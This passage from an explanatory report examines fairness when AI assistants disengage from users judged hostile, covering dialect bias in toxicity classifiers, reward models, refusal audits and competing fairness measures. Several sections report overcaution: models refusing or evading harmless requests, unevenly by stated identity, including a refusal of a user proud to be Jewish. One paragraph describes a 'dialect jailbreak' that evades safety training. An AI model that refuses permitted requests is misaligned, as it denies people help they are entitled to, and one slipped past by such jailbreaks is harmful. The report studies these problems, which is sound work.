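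Speech-to-text errors are the clearest example of a harm that two of the definitions could miss. Suppose someone whose disability prevents them from using a keyboard dictates a question about a spreadsheet, and the software turns "sheet" into an obscenity. The error raises their hostility score, although nothing in the chain from disability to dictation to error justifies cutting them off. The two definitions could miss this because the error may be a poor predictor of disability, and any effect it has on the system's accuracy doesn't come from revealing disability.

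A user who types in capital letters may be shouting or may find capitals easier to read. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI* (2025) allows for this ambiguity by calling one variable a proxy for another if there is some context in which knowing the first lets you infer the second. Capitals reveal a lot about a user's eyesight if the user has also asked for larger text, but little on their own.

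Blunt phrasing could mislead a system trained on other people's arguments. Zhang and colleagues found that Wikipedia conversations were more likely to turn hostile if they opened with direct language, and less likely if they opened with hedges. Someone writing in a second language, however, may leave out hedges because they haven't learned them. Bluntness might still help predict abuse on average, but a company that penalizes only sustained cruelty would struggle to justify disengaging because of it.

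Systems that judge users by network location can penalize them for what strangers do. Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users*, a post on the blog of the internet company Cloudflare, that hundreds or even thousands of people may share one internet address. Security measures that treat the address as a single user can therefore hurt bystanders, especially in developing regions. Slides from the Multi-Service Networking Workshop (2025) report that addresses shared by a carrier's customers were three times as likely to be rate-limited as unshared ones, even though the two groups had similar scores for automated traffic. As a share of a country's addresses, these shared addresses are most common in Africa and in Central and South-East Asia.

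The shared addresses also sent proportionally 16 times as many requests, which may explain the limits. If so, the limits' usefulness did not depend on nationality, and Prince and Schwarcz would not call them proxy discrimination. Even so, a person can lose access to an assistant because of a stranger on the same network.

Previous flags can record a rule's mistakes as well as real abuse, though they look like the fairest ground in the table because they seem to record what the user did. If the swearing rule created them, 30% of civil users in group B would have a record after one round of flagging, compared with 10% in group A. A flag that records real abuse could reasonably count as a resolving variable, but one that records a misreading carries the mistake into the next decision. A company that uses these records should at least separate confirmed abuse from unchecked flags.

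These features would probably all fall short of the strictest standard, which requires a criterion to be "inextricably linked" to a protected trait, as pregnancy is to sex. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) takes this standard from European case law.

### Does correcting for membership treat people unequally?

With a threshold of 3%, a system that knows the groups warns a swearing user in group A and ignores a user in group B who wrote the same words. The user in group A could reasonably object that this is unequal treatment. Phelps's employer also treats people differently because of their group, even when the evidence about them is the same.

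Equal treatment can mean responding in the same way to users who say the same words or to users who are equally likely to be abusive. A user in group A who swears is nearly three times as likely to be abusive as a user in group B who swears, so a system that disengages from both has much weaker evidence against the user in group B.

This reply could also be used against group B. If 5% of its members were abusive instead of 1%, a swearing user in the group would have a 12% chance of being abusive, and the same reasoning would support treating that user more harshly than one in group A. A company could avoid this by using group membership only to interpret the swearing. Swearing multiplies the odds of abuse by 8 in group A and by about 2.7 in group B, and the company could apply those multipliers to the same starting odds for everyone. It would then need a moral justification for ignoring a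 real difference in how common abuse is in the two groups.

Prince and Schwarcz discuss a method in which engineers include group membership in the training data, so that other features don't absorb its predictive value. When the system makes a prediction, it uses the population average for membership instead of each person's own. This would stop homework questions from standing in for age. But Prince and Schwarcz admit that a company that learned a trait was predictive might be tempted to discriminate deliberately, and that the method might not be legal. The method also wouldn't help group B, since swearing would still have the same weight for everyone.

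The system must also know a user's group to use it in individual decisions. Many users would not want to tell a chatbot their race or disability, and guessing is unreliable, as Zaman and Garimella's results show. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that decisions can be independent of the guessed group without being independent of the real one. If the system recognized only half of group B and ignored swearing from that half, it would still wrongly flag 30% of civil users in the other half, assuming both halves swear equally often. *DAIQ* (2025) warns that other software may keep the guesses after the conversation ends, creating profiles that users cannot inspect, correct or opt out of.

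It is often better to find a signal that works equally well for both groups. Suppose that 70% of abusive users and 1% of civil users in each group insult the assistant. A rule that flags these insults catches 70 abusive users and wrongly flags 99 civil ones in each group, so its precision is 41%. The total number of civil users wrongly flagged falls from 3,960 to 198, and the system doesn't need data on anyone's group membership. The company would still need membership data from a sample of users, perhaps volunteers, to discover that swearing was a poor signal for group B and to check that insults were a better one. The objection about unequal treatment is much weaker here because the same rule applies to everyone.

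A signal like that may not exist. Kilbertus's thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), explains that a system without access to group membership generally can't remove the influences people reject without also removing some they accept. For example, if a classifier often misreads one dialect, giving its score less weight for everyone would also discard good evidence of abuse. In an ambiguous case, an assistant can ask whether the user is angry at it or at the code.

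## Which users are wrongly read as hostile

If a classifier misreads a dialect as hostile, a company that relies on the classifier will cut off speakers of that dialect more often than other users who behave no worse. Researchers have studied this closely for African American English, which many Black Americans use, some only in certain settings, and others never use. It appears in some of the work below as African American Language or African American Vernacular English. There is less evidence on disability and second-language writing. Most of the studies measure what classifiers flag or what assistants refuse to answer, so they are only indirect evidence of whom assistants cut off for abuse.

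### Toxicity classifiers and African American English

Perspective, a tool from Google's parent company, scores how toxic a text is. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) compared Perspective's scores for sentences with the same meaning. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%. "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of African American English understand as harmless, scored 95%.

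Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets that crowd workers had labeled. A program estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. The first classifier labeled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, but 9.0% of those in "white-aligned" English, the program's category for wording typical of white Americans. The second labeled 26.0% of the non-abusive tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English.

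The problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy. The first classifier was more accurate on tweets in African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned tweets (87.5%), even though it wrongly flagged the former five times as often. Crowd workers had labeled about three-quarters of that collection offensive, and tweets in African American English were much more likely to get that label. A classifier could therefore agree with the workers most of the time by calling nearly every tweet in the dialect offensive.

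The 46.3% figure probably overstates what would happen in ordinary conversation. The researchers who built the collection searched Twitter for terms from a database of hate speech, so even the harmless tweets in it tended to contain a suspicious word. But the figure could also be too low for the collection itself. If the workers mistook some harmless tweets in African American English for offensive ones, the classifier was scored as correct when it repeated their mistakes.

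To find out whether the workers were making such mistakes, Sap and colleagues had new workers rate 1,351 tweets. Three-quarters of the new workers who gave their race were white. When the new workers were told nothing about dialect, they judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. This fell to 33.1% when they were told the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to think about the author's likely race. Some workers may have understood the tweets better, while others may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. In either case, the labels depended on what the workers knew about the author, and a classifier trained on labels from workers without that information would reproduce their guesses.

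Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five labeled collections. They ran the classifiers on samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly used language associated with Black Americans and 14.5 million by people who mostly used language associated with white Americans. Sap and colleagues also applied their first classifier to larger collections, including one whose writers had reported their own race.

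| What the researchers measured | African American English or Black authors | White-aligned English or white authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues: inoffensive tweets labeled offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% | 5.1 |
| Sap and colleagues: average predicted chance of being offensive, by dialect | 38.7% | 18.5% | 2.1 |
| Sap and colleagues: the same, by self-reported race | 20.0% | 13.5% | 1.5 |
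| Davidson and colleagues: all tweets labeled offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Davidson and colleagues: all tweets labeled harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

Only the first row shows false positive rates. For the other rows, nobody had checked whether the tweets were offensive, so part of the gap could reflect a real difference in what people wrote. Davidson and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing tweets that contained the same keyword, such as a sexist insult that people also use casually. The gap usually shrank but did not disappear.

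The gap is also smaller when authors are grouped by self-reported race than when they are grouped by dialect. These rows come from different datasets, but we would expect this pattern if the classifier reacts to wording, because many Black authors write in mainstream English some or all of the time. An audit that compared only Black and white users could therefore underestimate the harm to those who write in the dialect.

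If an assistant required several flagged messages before disengaging, it would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could fall more unevenly between the groups. Suppose an assistant had the first classifier's false positive rates of 46.3% and 9.0%, and ended a conversation only after flagging three harmless messages in a row. If the errors were independent, it would wrongly cut off 9.9% of users in the first group (0.463³) and 0.07% in the second (0.09³). The ratio between the groups would rise from about 5 to about 136. In practice the classifier would probably repeat its errors, so waiting would help speakers of the dialect less than this suggests.

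### Reclaimed slurs and other languages

The problem persisted in later tools. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) tested several scoring tools, including Perspective and the open-source Detoxify, on tweets, YouTube data and spoken interviews. It found that most of the tools were biased against expressions from African American English.

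Reclaimed slurs are particularly difficult because the same word can be an attack from a stranger or a greeting between friends. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, describe a 2021 test of four classifiers on pairs of hateful and harmless sentences. The classifiers handled harmless profanity almost perfectly but correctly recognized only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, and two commercial services did worst. Sabadin and colleagues think the results differ because training data contains plenty of friendly swearing but few examples of people using a slur in solidarity. If so, better examples should reduce the errors.

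AI systems can misread whole phrases as well as single words. Sabadin and colleagues also cite research in which a toxicity tool rated many accounts of prominent American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults, partly to cope with real hostility. A user who teases an assistant in the same spirit could look abusive to a system whose training examples of insults were all meant to hurt.

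Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current guard models, which are language models that check text for harmful content. The test used harmful messages and similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the two kinds apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between languages grew as the systems improved.

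Sabadin and colleagues warn that if an auditor counts only false positives, a system can look fair even to speakers of the language it handles worst. A system that flags nothing in Arabic has a false positive rate of zero, but only because it can't detect abuse in Arabic. On a social platform, this leaves Arabic speakers exposed to abuse from others. In a private chat, the abuse is aimed at the assistant, so the user loses little if the system misses it. But Arabic speakers could lose a lot if a company responded to the missed abuse by lowering the threshold for flagging Arabic messages without improving the system's accuracy in Arabic.

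### Reward models

The same kind of error could also affect how an assistant learns to respond. Many developers train assistants with reward models, which score replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 examples in which the better reply was known. They used software to translate the prompts and replies from mainstream English into African American English, then compared how often each model picked the better reply in each dialect.

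All 17 reward models were less accurate in African American English, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model scored a refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but scored a reply containing a number higher when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Another, given a question about where to have a sick dog put down, scored a supportive answer higher in mainstream English and a flat refusal higher in the dialect. Training with such models could make an assistant too permissive with some speakers of the dialect and too strict with others.

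The evidence that reward models penalize African American English itself is weaker. All 17 models gave higher average scores to the mainstream version of the machine-translated replies. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American English version significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. Awkward machine translation may explain part of the gap on the machine-translated replies, since speakers of the dialect rated text from one of the translation tools only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The human-written texts were also an imperfect test, because most were social media posts with no prompt, which reward models do not normally score.

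Mire and colleagues also found that when a prompt was in African American English, the reward models scored replies in mainstream English higher than replies in the dialect. That may not be a harm, because in a study they cite, speakers of the dialect had more trust in a chatbot that used standard English than in one that used their dialect.

### Disability, crisis and second-language writing

These studies sorted text by dialect or language, so they do not show how often classifiers misread disabled people, but the risk is easy to see in some cases. A minority of people with Tourette syndrome involuntarily blurt out obscenities, which a voice assistant would receive as part of the request. A system that treats bluntness as a warning sign, as the Wikipedia forecasting models did, could also misread an autistic user who writes bluntly.

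Assistants may misclassify users in a mental-health crisis as hostile, but the evidence is slight. Ensign and colleagues listed mental health concerns among the subjects that led models to leave conversations. They did not report how often the users had been hostile, so it is unclear whether the models misclassified distress as abuse or avoided the subject.

Most research on second-language users gives the model a description of the user's English rather than text the user wrote. *Dialect vs Demographics* summarizes a study by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered factual questions after reading a short biography of the user. All three gave less accurate answers to people described as having poor English or little education, withheld information from them more often, and were more likely to talk down to them. The questions came from standard tests,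 so the study does not establish how a model reacts to the blunt or unusual phrasing of someone writing in a second language.

### Refusals and the user's stated identity

An assistant can refuse to discuss a topic without disengaging from the user or judging them hostile. But comparing its refusals across users shows whether it treats people differently because of who they seem to be.

In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, to test whether it refused some groups of users more often than others. Each conversation opened with an invented user's short autobiography, one of five that GPT-3.5 had written for each group. The user then asked for something the model sometimes refused, such as an explanation of how people cheat on tests. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, judged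 the replies and counted a polite change of subject as a refusal.

When asked for illegal or restricted information, GPT-3.5 refused women more often than men, younger users more often than older ones, and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups. It also refused political requests more often when they clashed with the user's views. When asked to defend a conservative position, it refused conservatives 44% of the time and liberals 76% of the time. For liberal positions, it refused conservatives 68% of the time and liberals 40%.

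GPT-3.5 refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers football team more often than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles, by 5% for requests for restricted information and 10% for left-leaning political requests. It also tended to treat fans of teams with conservative followings more like conservatives. Users who mention a team at the start of a conversation are unlikely to expect it to affect which questions the model answers.

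The results for restricted information are less reliable than those for politics. When Li and colleagues compared two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group, refusals of requests for restricted information differed significantly between the sets, but refusals of political requests did not. The gap between women and men could therefore come from the ten biographies used, especially since the women's biographies mentioned gender and the men's did not. Some of the age gap may also be appropriate, because the youngest users were presented as 13 to 17.

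### Stating an identity and writing in dialect

*Dialect vs Demographics* separates what users say about themselves from how they write. The researchers collected over 24,000 responses from two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. They asked for a one-sentence response to each of 2,219 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion or politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". The sentences came from a dataset based on Wikipedia.

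In three versions, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the other three, the user gave no biography and wrote the instruction in African American English, in Singlish (the English widely spoken in Singapore) or in plain English. The unfinished sentence was the same in all six versions.

Qwen refused nothing, so all the results on refusals come from Gemma. Each row below covers 2,201 prompts.

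| How the user wrote | Refusals, broadly defined | Rate | Explicit refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said he was Black | 637 | 28.9% | 7 |
| Said he was white | 455 | 20.7% | 15 |
| Said he was Singaporean | 414 | 18.8% | 6 |
| African American English, no biography | 119 | 5.4% | 3 |
| Plain English, no biography | 100 | 4.5% | 5 |
| Singlish, no biography | 18 | 0.8% | 2 |

Here, an instruction in African American English produced almost the same number of refusals as one in plain English, and far fewer than a plain-English introduction in which the user said he was Black. Research on toxicity classifiers might lead one to expect models to read the dialect as hostile, but if they did, it should have produced many more refusals than plain English.

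The researchers call this a "dialect jailbreak" and argue that the dialects evade safety training that reacts to explicit words about identity. The row for plain English makes that explanation doubtful for African American English, which was refused at least as often as plain English from a user who gave no biography. Most of the difference comes from the biography. Even a man who said he was white was refused more than four times as often as someone who wrote in plain English and gave no biography. Race still mattered among users with biographies, since the Black user's refusal rate was 8 percentage points higher than the white user's. Singlish fits the researchers' explanation better, because its refusal rate was well below that for plain English.

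The broad definition of a refusal also matters, because 98% of the 1,743 refusals were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. This is a fairly natural reply to an unfinished sentence, which is what the prompt was. The researchers count it as a refusal because the user has to do extra work to get an answer, and they point out that Gemma asked some users for more text but completed the same sentence for others. That is a reasonable way to measure unequal service, but asking for the rest of a sentence is not an accusation of abuse. Explicit refusals were rare, and the white user got the most of them.

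Another limit is that every prompt used the same instruction in African American English. The researchers wrote it with help from a language model and checked it against linguistic guides. It included "I'ma", "wif" and "lil'" but no profanity or reclaimed slurs, which are the features most likely to set off a toxicity classifier. The 5.4% rate therefore describes only Gemma's reaction to one friendly sentence across 2,201 prompts. A speaker of the dialect who is annoyed by a third wrong answer would write quite differently.

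A model that rarely refuses dialect speakers may still be biased against them. The researchers cite Hofmann and colleagues, who found that language models described African Americans positively when race was mentioned but judged them negatively when only dialect suggested it. In the researchers' own data, replies to users without biographies were closer to the Wikipedia text and portrayed people more negatively, but the differences were only about 0.02 on scales of roughly 0 to 1.

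The penalty for stating an identity could carry over into later conversations. Both Li and colleagues and *Dialect vs Demographics* point out that some assistants remember facts about users. Someone who once mentioned being Black while asking about a skin condition might get more evasive answers about politics months later.

### Prompts that mention a group

People also name their own group simply because they are writing about their lives. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open models with more than 7 million prompts and replies. They separated refusals of harmless prompts from harmful answers to toxic ones. They used two other language models to judge the replies, and both gave nearly identical estimates of how often each audited model refused harmless prompts.

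On a set of harmless prompts that sound risky, Mistral 7B refused fewer than 0.1%, while Airavata 7B, a model developed for India, refused 41%. Models that refused more harmless prompts did not tend to give fewer harmful answers, and the correlation between the two rates was almost exactly zero.

Mentioning certain groups made unnecessary refusals more likely. On another set of harmless prompts, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% overall. An older version, Llama 3 8B, refused to answer a user who had written only that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish. The stated reason was that a reply might seem discriminatory.

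Al Hasan and Biswas found that models were generally worse at resisting attacks on disabled people than attacks on racial or religious groups. One model, Airavata, produced harmful content in response to 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability, about twice its overall rate on the same test. Disabled people may therefore get too little protection when others write about them, but the results don't show whether assistants misread disabled people's own messages.

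The audit varied the group that a prompt was about, and the prompts usually gave no information about the user. But a Jewish person is probably more likely than others to ask about being Jewish. If the assistant counted each refusal against the user, that person could build up a bad record by asking harmless questions about their own life.

### Behavioral flags in hospitals

None of these studies measured how often assistants disengage from different groups of users because of abuse. Guey and colleagues measured disengagement, but they varied the language of the scripts and gave no other sign of who was writing. The evidence makes it plausible that a misread dialect could lead to a high hostility score, and that score to a closed conversation, but the last step remains untested for any particular group.

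Some hospitals add a behavioral flag to the records of patients whom staff consider potentially violent, to warn the next nurse or doctor. The flag is often based on an employee's account of an earlier incident. If staff more readily interpret fear or pain as aggression in one group of patients, that group will get more flags for the same behavior. Staff may then be warier of flagged patients, which could itself make encounters tense. An AI assistant that became curt with users with high hostility scores could create the same problem.

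Different flag rates for Black and white patients would not by themselves prove this. A researcher would also need to know how often patients in each group had actually threatened or attacked someone, and many incidents go unrecorded. Davidson and colleagues' comparison of flagged tweets has the same problem because it also counts flags without an independent record of the behavior.

Hospitals flag patients who may be violent to protect staff from injury, which is a much stronger reason to act before anything happens than the chance that a company's chatbot will be insulted. A hospital can also respond to a flag by sending a second member of staff while still treating the patient. If an assistant disengages because of a flag, the user loses the help they came for.

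## Measures of equal treatment and why they conflict

To judge whether a system flags one group unfairly, one has to decide what should be equal between groups. Much of the debate concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of rearrest. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica studied its scores in Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that defendants with the same score had roughly the same chance of rearrest, whatever their race. Both claims can be true at once, as *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) explains.

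A company that disengages from users because of a hostility score could end up in the same argument. Below, a civil conversation is one that is not abusive and would not have become abusive. All numbers about users are invented.

### Measures that compare groups

Four of the common measures compare groups as a whole. "Pr" stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given".

- Equal flag rates: Pr(flag | group) is the same for every group.
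- Equal false positive rates: Pr(flag | civil, group) is the same for every group.
- Equal precision: Pr(abusive | flag, group) is the same for every group.
- Calibration: Pr(abusive | score = s, group) is the same for every group, at every score s.

A company can satisfy any one of these measures and still treat people badly. For example, it could equalize flag rates by cutting off the 1% of Group X who make threats and a random 1% of Group Y. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule”* similarly argues that tests comparing selection rates, such as those in hiring, often miss practices that deserve scrutiny and pick out others that don't.

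Two groups' false positive rates can become equal without helping anyone who was wrongly flagged. Suppose a system cuts off 100 of Group Y's 5,000 civil users, a rate of 2%, compared with 1% in Group X. A school then signs up 5,000 pupils from Group Y, who use the assistant for homework and are never flagged. Group Y's rate falls to 1%, but the same 100 people are still cut off. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives a harsher example, in which police start arresting more Black people for minor drug crimes. If courts release these low-risk defendants before trial, the false positive rate for Black defendants falls, although the extra arrests have arguably hurt Black people.

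Equal precision can hide a double standard. Suppose the system flags 100 users in Group X, each with a 60% chance of being abusive. In Group Y, it flags 25 users with a 90% chance and 75 with a 50% chance. Precision is 60% in both groups, but a 50% chance is enough to lose service in Group Y and not in Group X. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Precision is an average over everyone flagged, so it gives little information about the people closest to the threshold, where a double standard would appear.

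Calibrated scores can still lead a company to cut off mostly civil people. Suppose 10% of conversations from one internet provider are abusive, compared with 1% from all others. A company that looks only at the provider gives that provider's customers a score of 0.10 and everyone else 0.01, then cuts off anyone above 0.05. These scores are calibrated if the two groups are equally abusive among each provider's customers. But nine in ten of the people cut off are civil, and they could include most of Group Y if most of Group Y uses that provider. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare such scoring to redlining, in which banks refused loans to creditworthy people because of their neighborhood.

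Calibration doesn't guarantee equal precision either. If most flagged users in Group X score 0.9 and most in Group Y score 0.6, flags are right more often in Group X, even though a given score means the same thing in both groups.

### Measures that compare individuals

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require a system to treat similar people similarly. Formally, for any two users x and y,

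D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y),

where M gives each user a probability of losing service, D measures how far apart those probabilities are, and d measures how different the users are. Closing every conversation after one message would pass, because it treats everyone identically.

The choice of d is a more realistic loophole. A company might call two messages similar if a toxicity classifier gives them similar scores. If the classifier misreads a dialect, a harmless sentence in that dialect will count as similar to an insult, and the rule will require treating them similarly. As *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) points out, the people who set the policy have to define this distance, which is not simple.

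Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with an imagined version of themselves. A decision is fair if the person would have received the same one had they belonged to a different group. If the decision involves chance, the requirement is

Pr(flag if group = g | this user's data) = Pr(flag if group = g′ | this user's data)

for the user's actual group g and every alternative g′. They prefer this to purely statistical measures because those cannot reveal how the unfairness arises.

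To apply this measure, the company must work out what the user would have written as a member of the other group. If its causal model leaves out the influence of race on dialect, the imagined user writes in the same dialect, so a system that penalizes that dialect passes. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) explains that the measure has no definite meaning until someone chooses which imagined worlds to compare.

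The measure can also be too strict. According to *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, a conference poster, a prediction is counterfactually unfair if any variable in it is sensitive to group membership. Suppose men threaten assistants slightly more often than women because of how they grew up. A rule against threats would then fail the test, though few people would object to it. With Kilbertus and colleagues' "resolving" variables, a company can avoid this problem by defending particular reasons for a difference.

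### Deriving the conflict

Suppose a share p of a group's N conversations is abusive, and the system catches a share T of those, its true positive rate. It therefore flags N × p × T abusive conversations. For each of these, it also flags (1 − precision) ÷ precision civil ones. Dividing the number of civil conversations flagged by the N × (1 − p) civil conversations in total gives the equation in Chouldechova (2017), *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

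false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × true positive rate.

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the group with more abuse must have the higher false positive rate, unless the system never flags a civil conversation or never catches an abusive one.

Suppose each group has 30,000 conversations, with a base rate of 1% in Group X and 2% in Group Y. At a precision of 60% and a true positive rate of 80%, the system correctly flags 240 conversations in Group X and wrongly flags 160 of the 29,700 civil ones. In Group Y, it correctly flags 480 and wrongly flags 320 of 29,400. The company can equalize any two of the three measures:

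| | Precision | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 60% | 80% | 0.54% |
| Group Y, same precision and true positive rate | 60% | 80% | 1.09% |
| Group Y, same precision and false positive rate | 60% | 40% | 0.54% |
| Group Y, same true and false positive rates | 75% | 80% | 0.54% |

The drawback of the third row is that the system must ignore 60% of Group Y's abuse. In the last row, the signal works equally well in both groups, and its flags are more often right in Group Y only because that group has more abuse. If the company responds by accepting weaker evidence against Group Y until precision is equal, more of Group Y's civil users will lose service.

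Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a parallel result about scores before anyone sets a threshold. They consider three conditions: calibration (which here also requires scores to be accurate probabilities), the same average score for civil people in both groups, and the same average score for abusive people in both groups. All three can hold only if the system predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result applies to human judges as well as algorithms, so replacing the classifier with a moderator wouldn't remove the conflict.

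Philosophers have tried weakening calibration. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that one weaker condition, base rate tracking, still conflicts with equal error rates. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) identifies another, Spanning, that is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases. A company that wants each score to mean exactly the same thing in every group still has to choose between that and equal error rates.

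How much the conflict matters depends on what happens to flagged users. Chouldechova shows that the gap in average penalty between innocent people in two groups equals the penalty times the gap in false positive rates. If each flag led to a 30-day suspension, the gap between 0.54% and 1.09% would mean that civil users in Group Y lost an average of four more hours of service. For a five-minute pause, the difference would be less than two seconds. These are averages, and the few people wrongly flagged bear the whole loss.

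### When the base rate is wrong

The equation requires a known base rate, but a company knows only how many conversations its raters or classifiers have labeled abusive. If they mistake a group's dialect for abuse, the company will overestimate that group's base rate.

Suppose both groups have a true base rate of 1%, but raters mistake 300 of Group Y's civil conversations for abuse. Group Y's labeled base rate becomes 2%, and the system in the second row of the table appears to have a precision of 60% for that group. If the system flags 80% of the mislabeled conversations, as it does with real abuse, only 240 of its 800 flags are correct, a true precision of 30%. Group Y's true false positive rate is 1.9%, three and a half times Group X's. The company might wrongly blame this gap on the impossibility results, which don't apply because the true base rates are equal.

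COMPAS has a similar problem because the police don't catch everyone who reoffends. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often, comparing groups by rearrests can mislead. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem, known as label bias, perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, because the racial mix of those arrests roughly matches what victims report. An AI company could similarly count only explicit threats and direct insults, which are probably harder to misread than a general impression of hostility.

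### The dispute over equal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that fairness means applying the same threshold to people who pose the same risk. If risk is distributed differently in two groups, a shared threshold usually produces different false positive rates, so equalizing those rates requires treating equally risky people differently.

They illustrate the harm with the Broward County data. Suppose society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a risk threshold of 25%. The least harmful way to equalize false positive rates is to use a threshold of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The 2018 paper prints these two figures the wrong way round, as its own discussion shows.) Courts would then detain some white defendants unnecessarily and release more high-risk Black defendants, whose victims would often be other Black people.

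Equal rates can also result from worse predictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel made the scores of Black defendants less informative, and the false positive rates became equal only when those scores were barely better than guessing. An AI company could similarly appear fairer by making its classifier less informative about Group Y.

The concern about other victims matters less for assistants. If an assistant is too lenient with abusive users in Group Y, other members of Group Y hardly suffer, because the abuse is aimed at the assistant. The company could also equalize the rates by raising Group Y's threshold without lowering Group X's. But someone in Group X could still complain that they lost service at a level of risk the company tolerates in Group Y.

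Long argues that unequal false positive rates aren't unfair in themselves, with the example of a teacher grading two classes. In the first, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the second, the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first class and 20 in the second, and 80% of the Bs are correct in each. Two of the 20 students who deserved an A in the first class wrongly get a B, a false positive rate of 10%. In the second class, four of 10 do, a rate of 40%. But a student in the second class has no reason to wish they had been in the first, because the teacher would have graded the same paper in the same way. Long concludes that the student can't complain that the unequal rates wrong their class.

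This is convincing for a system that reads a message the same way whoever sends it. It is less convincing for one that combines the message with a group average, as in Phelps's model, because a user from Group Y who lost service could then have good reason to wish they belonged to Group X. Long could reply that the real complaint is about using group membership as evidence, which is a separate question. Even so, a gap in false positive rates might be the first sign that a system uses group membership this way.

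Long also considers flags that bring a benefit. Suppose a high hostility score connected the user to a human agent instead of ending the chat. To equalize false positive rates, the company would have to require a higher score from the group with more hostility, which would make it harder for that group to get help.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) responds to critics of error-rate measures by arguing that calibration mainly concerns what to believe, whereas fairness usually concerns what to do. A juror who is 75% sure that someone threw a punch should find them liable in a civil case but acquit them in a criminal one, because a wrongful conviction is so much worse. The balance between false positives and false negatives reflects how much weight a system gives each kind of mistake. Hellman thinks a difference in that balance between groups is a reason to suspect unfairness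 but does not prove it, because different base rates can also cause such a difference. The suspicion justifies spending more to check the data, especially for groups that have suffered discrimination.

Hellman compares the ratio of the two error rates, but justifies this with the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer, which is about numbers of people. Comparing rates and comparing numbers can give different results. In the second row of the table, the system makes eight false positives for every three false negatives in both groups, yet the ratio of the rates is twice as high in Group Y. So it is unclear whether the system gives less weight to Group Y's civil users. Hellman's case for investigating the data doesn't depend on settling this, and it is particularly strong when abuse labels may be based on a misreading of dialect.

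Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in a longer paper with the same title as the 2018 one, extended the criticism to many other formal definitions of fairness. In their example of college admissions, several popular definitions lead to a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than the college could otherwise have admitted. They recommend judging a policy by its consequences instead. They also mention a 2019 Idaho bill, which never passed, that would have required equal error rates from tools that assess defendants before trial.

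### Matching the measure to the purpose

In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky complain that AI governance documents offer little guidance on choosing between competing versions of fairness. For disengagement, the choice depends on who is assessing fairness and for what purpose.

A civil user who fears being shut out should care most about the false positive rate, which measures how often the system shuts out civil users in their group. A large gap in this rate between groups is a reason to investigate, but not necessarily to set different thresholds.

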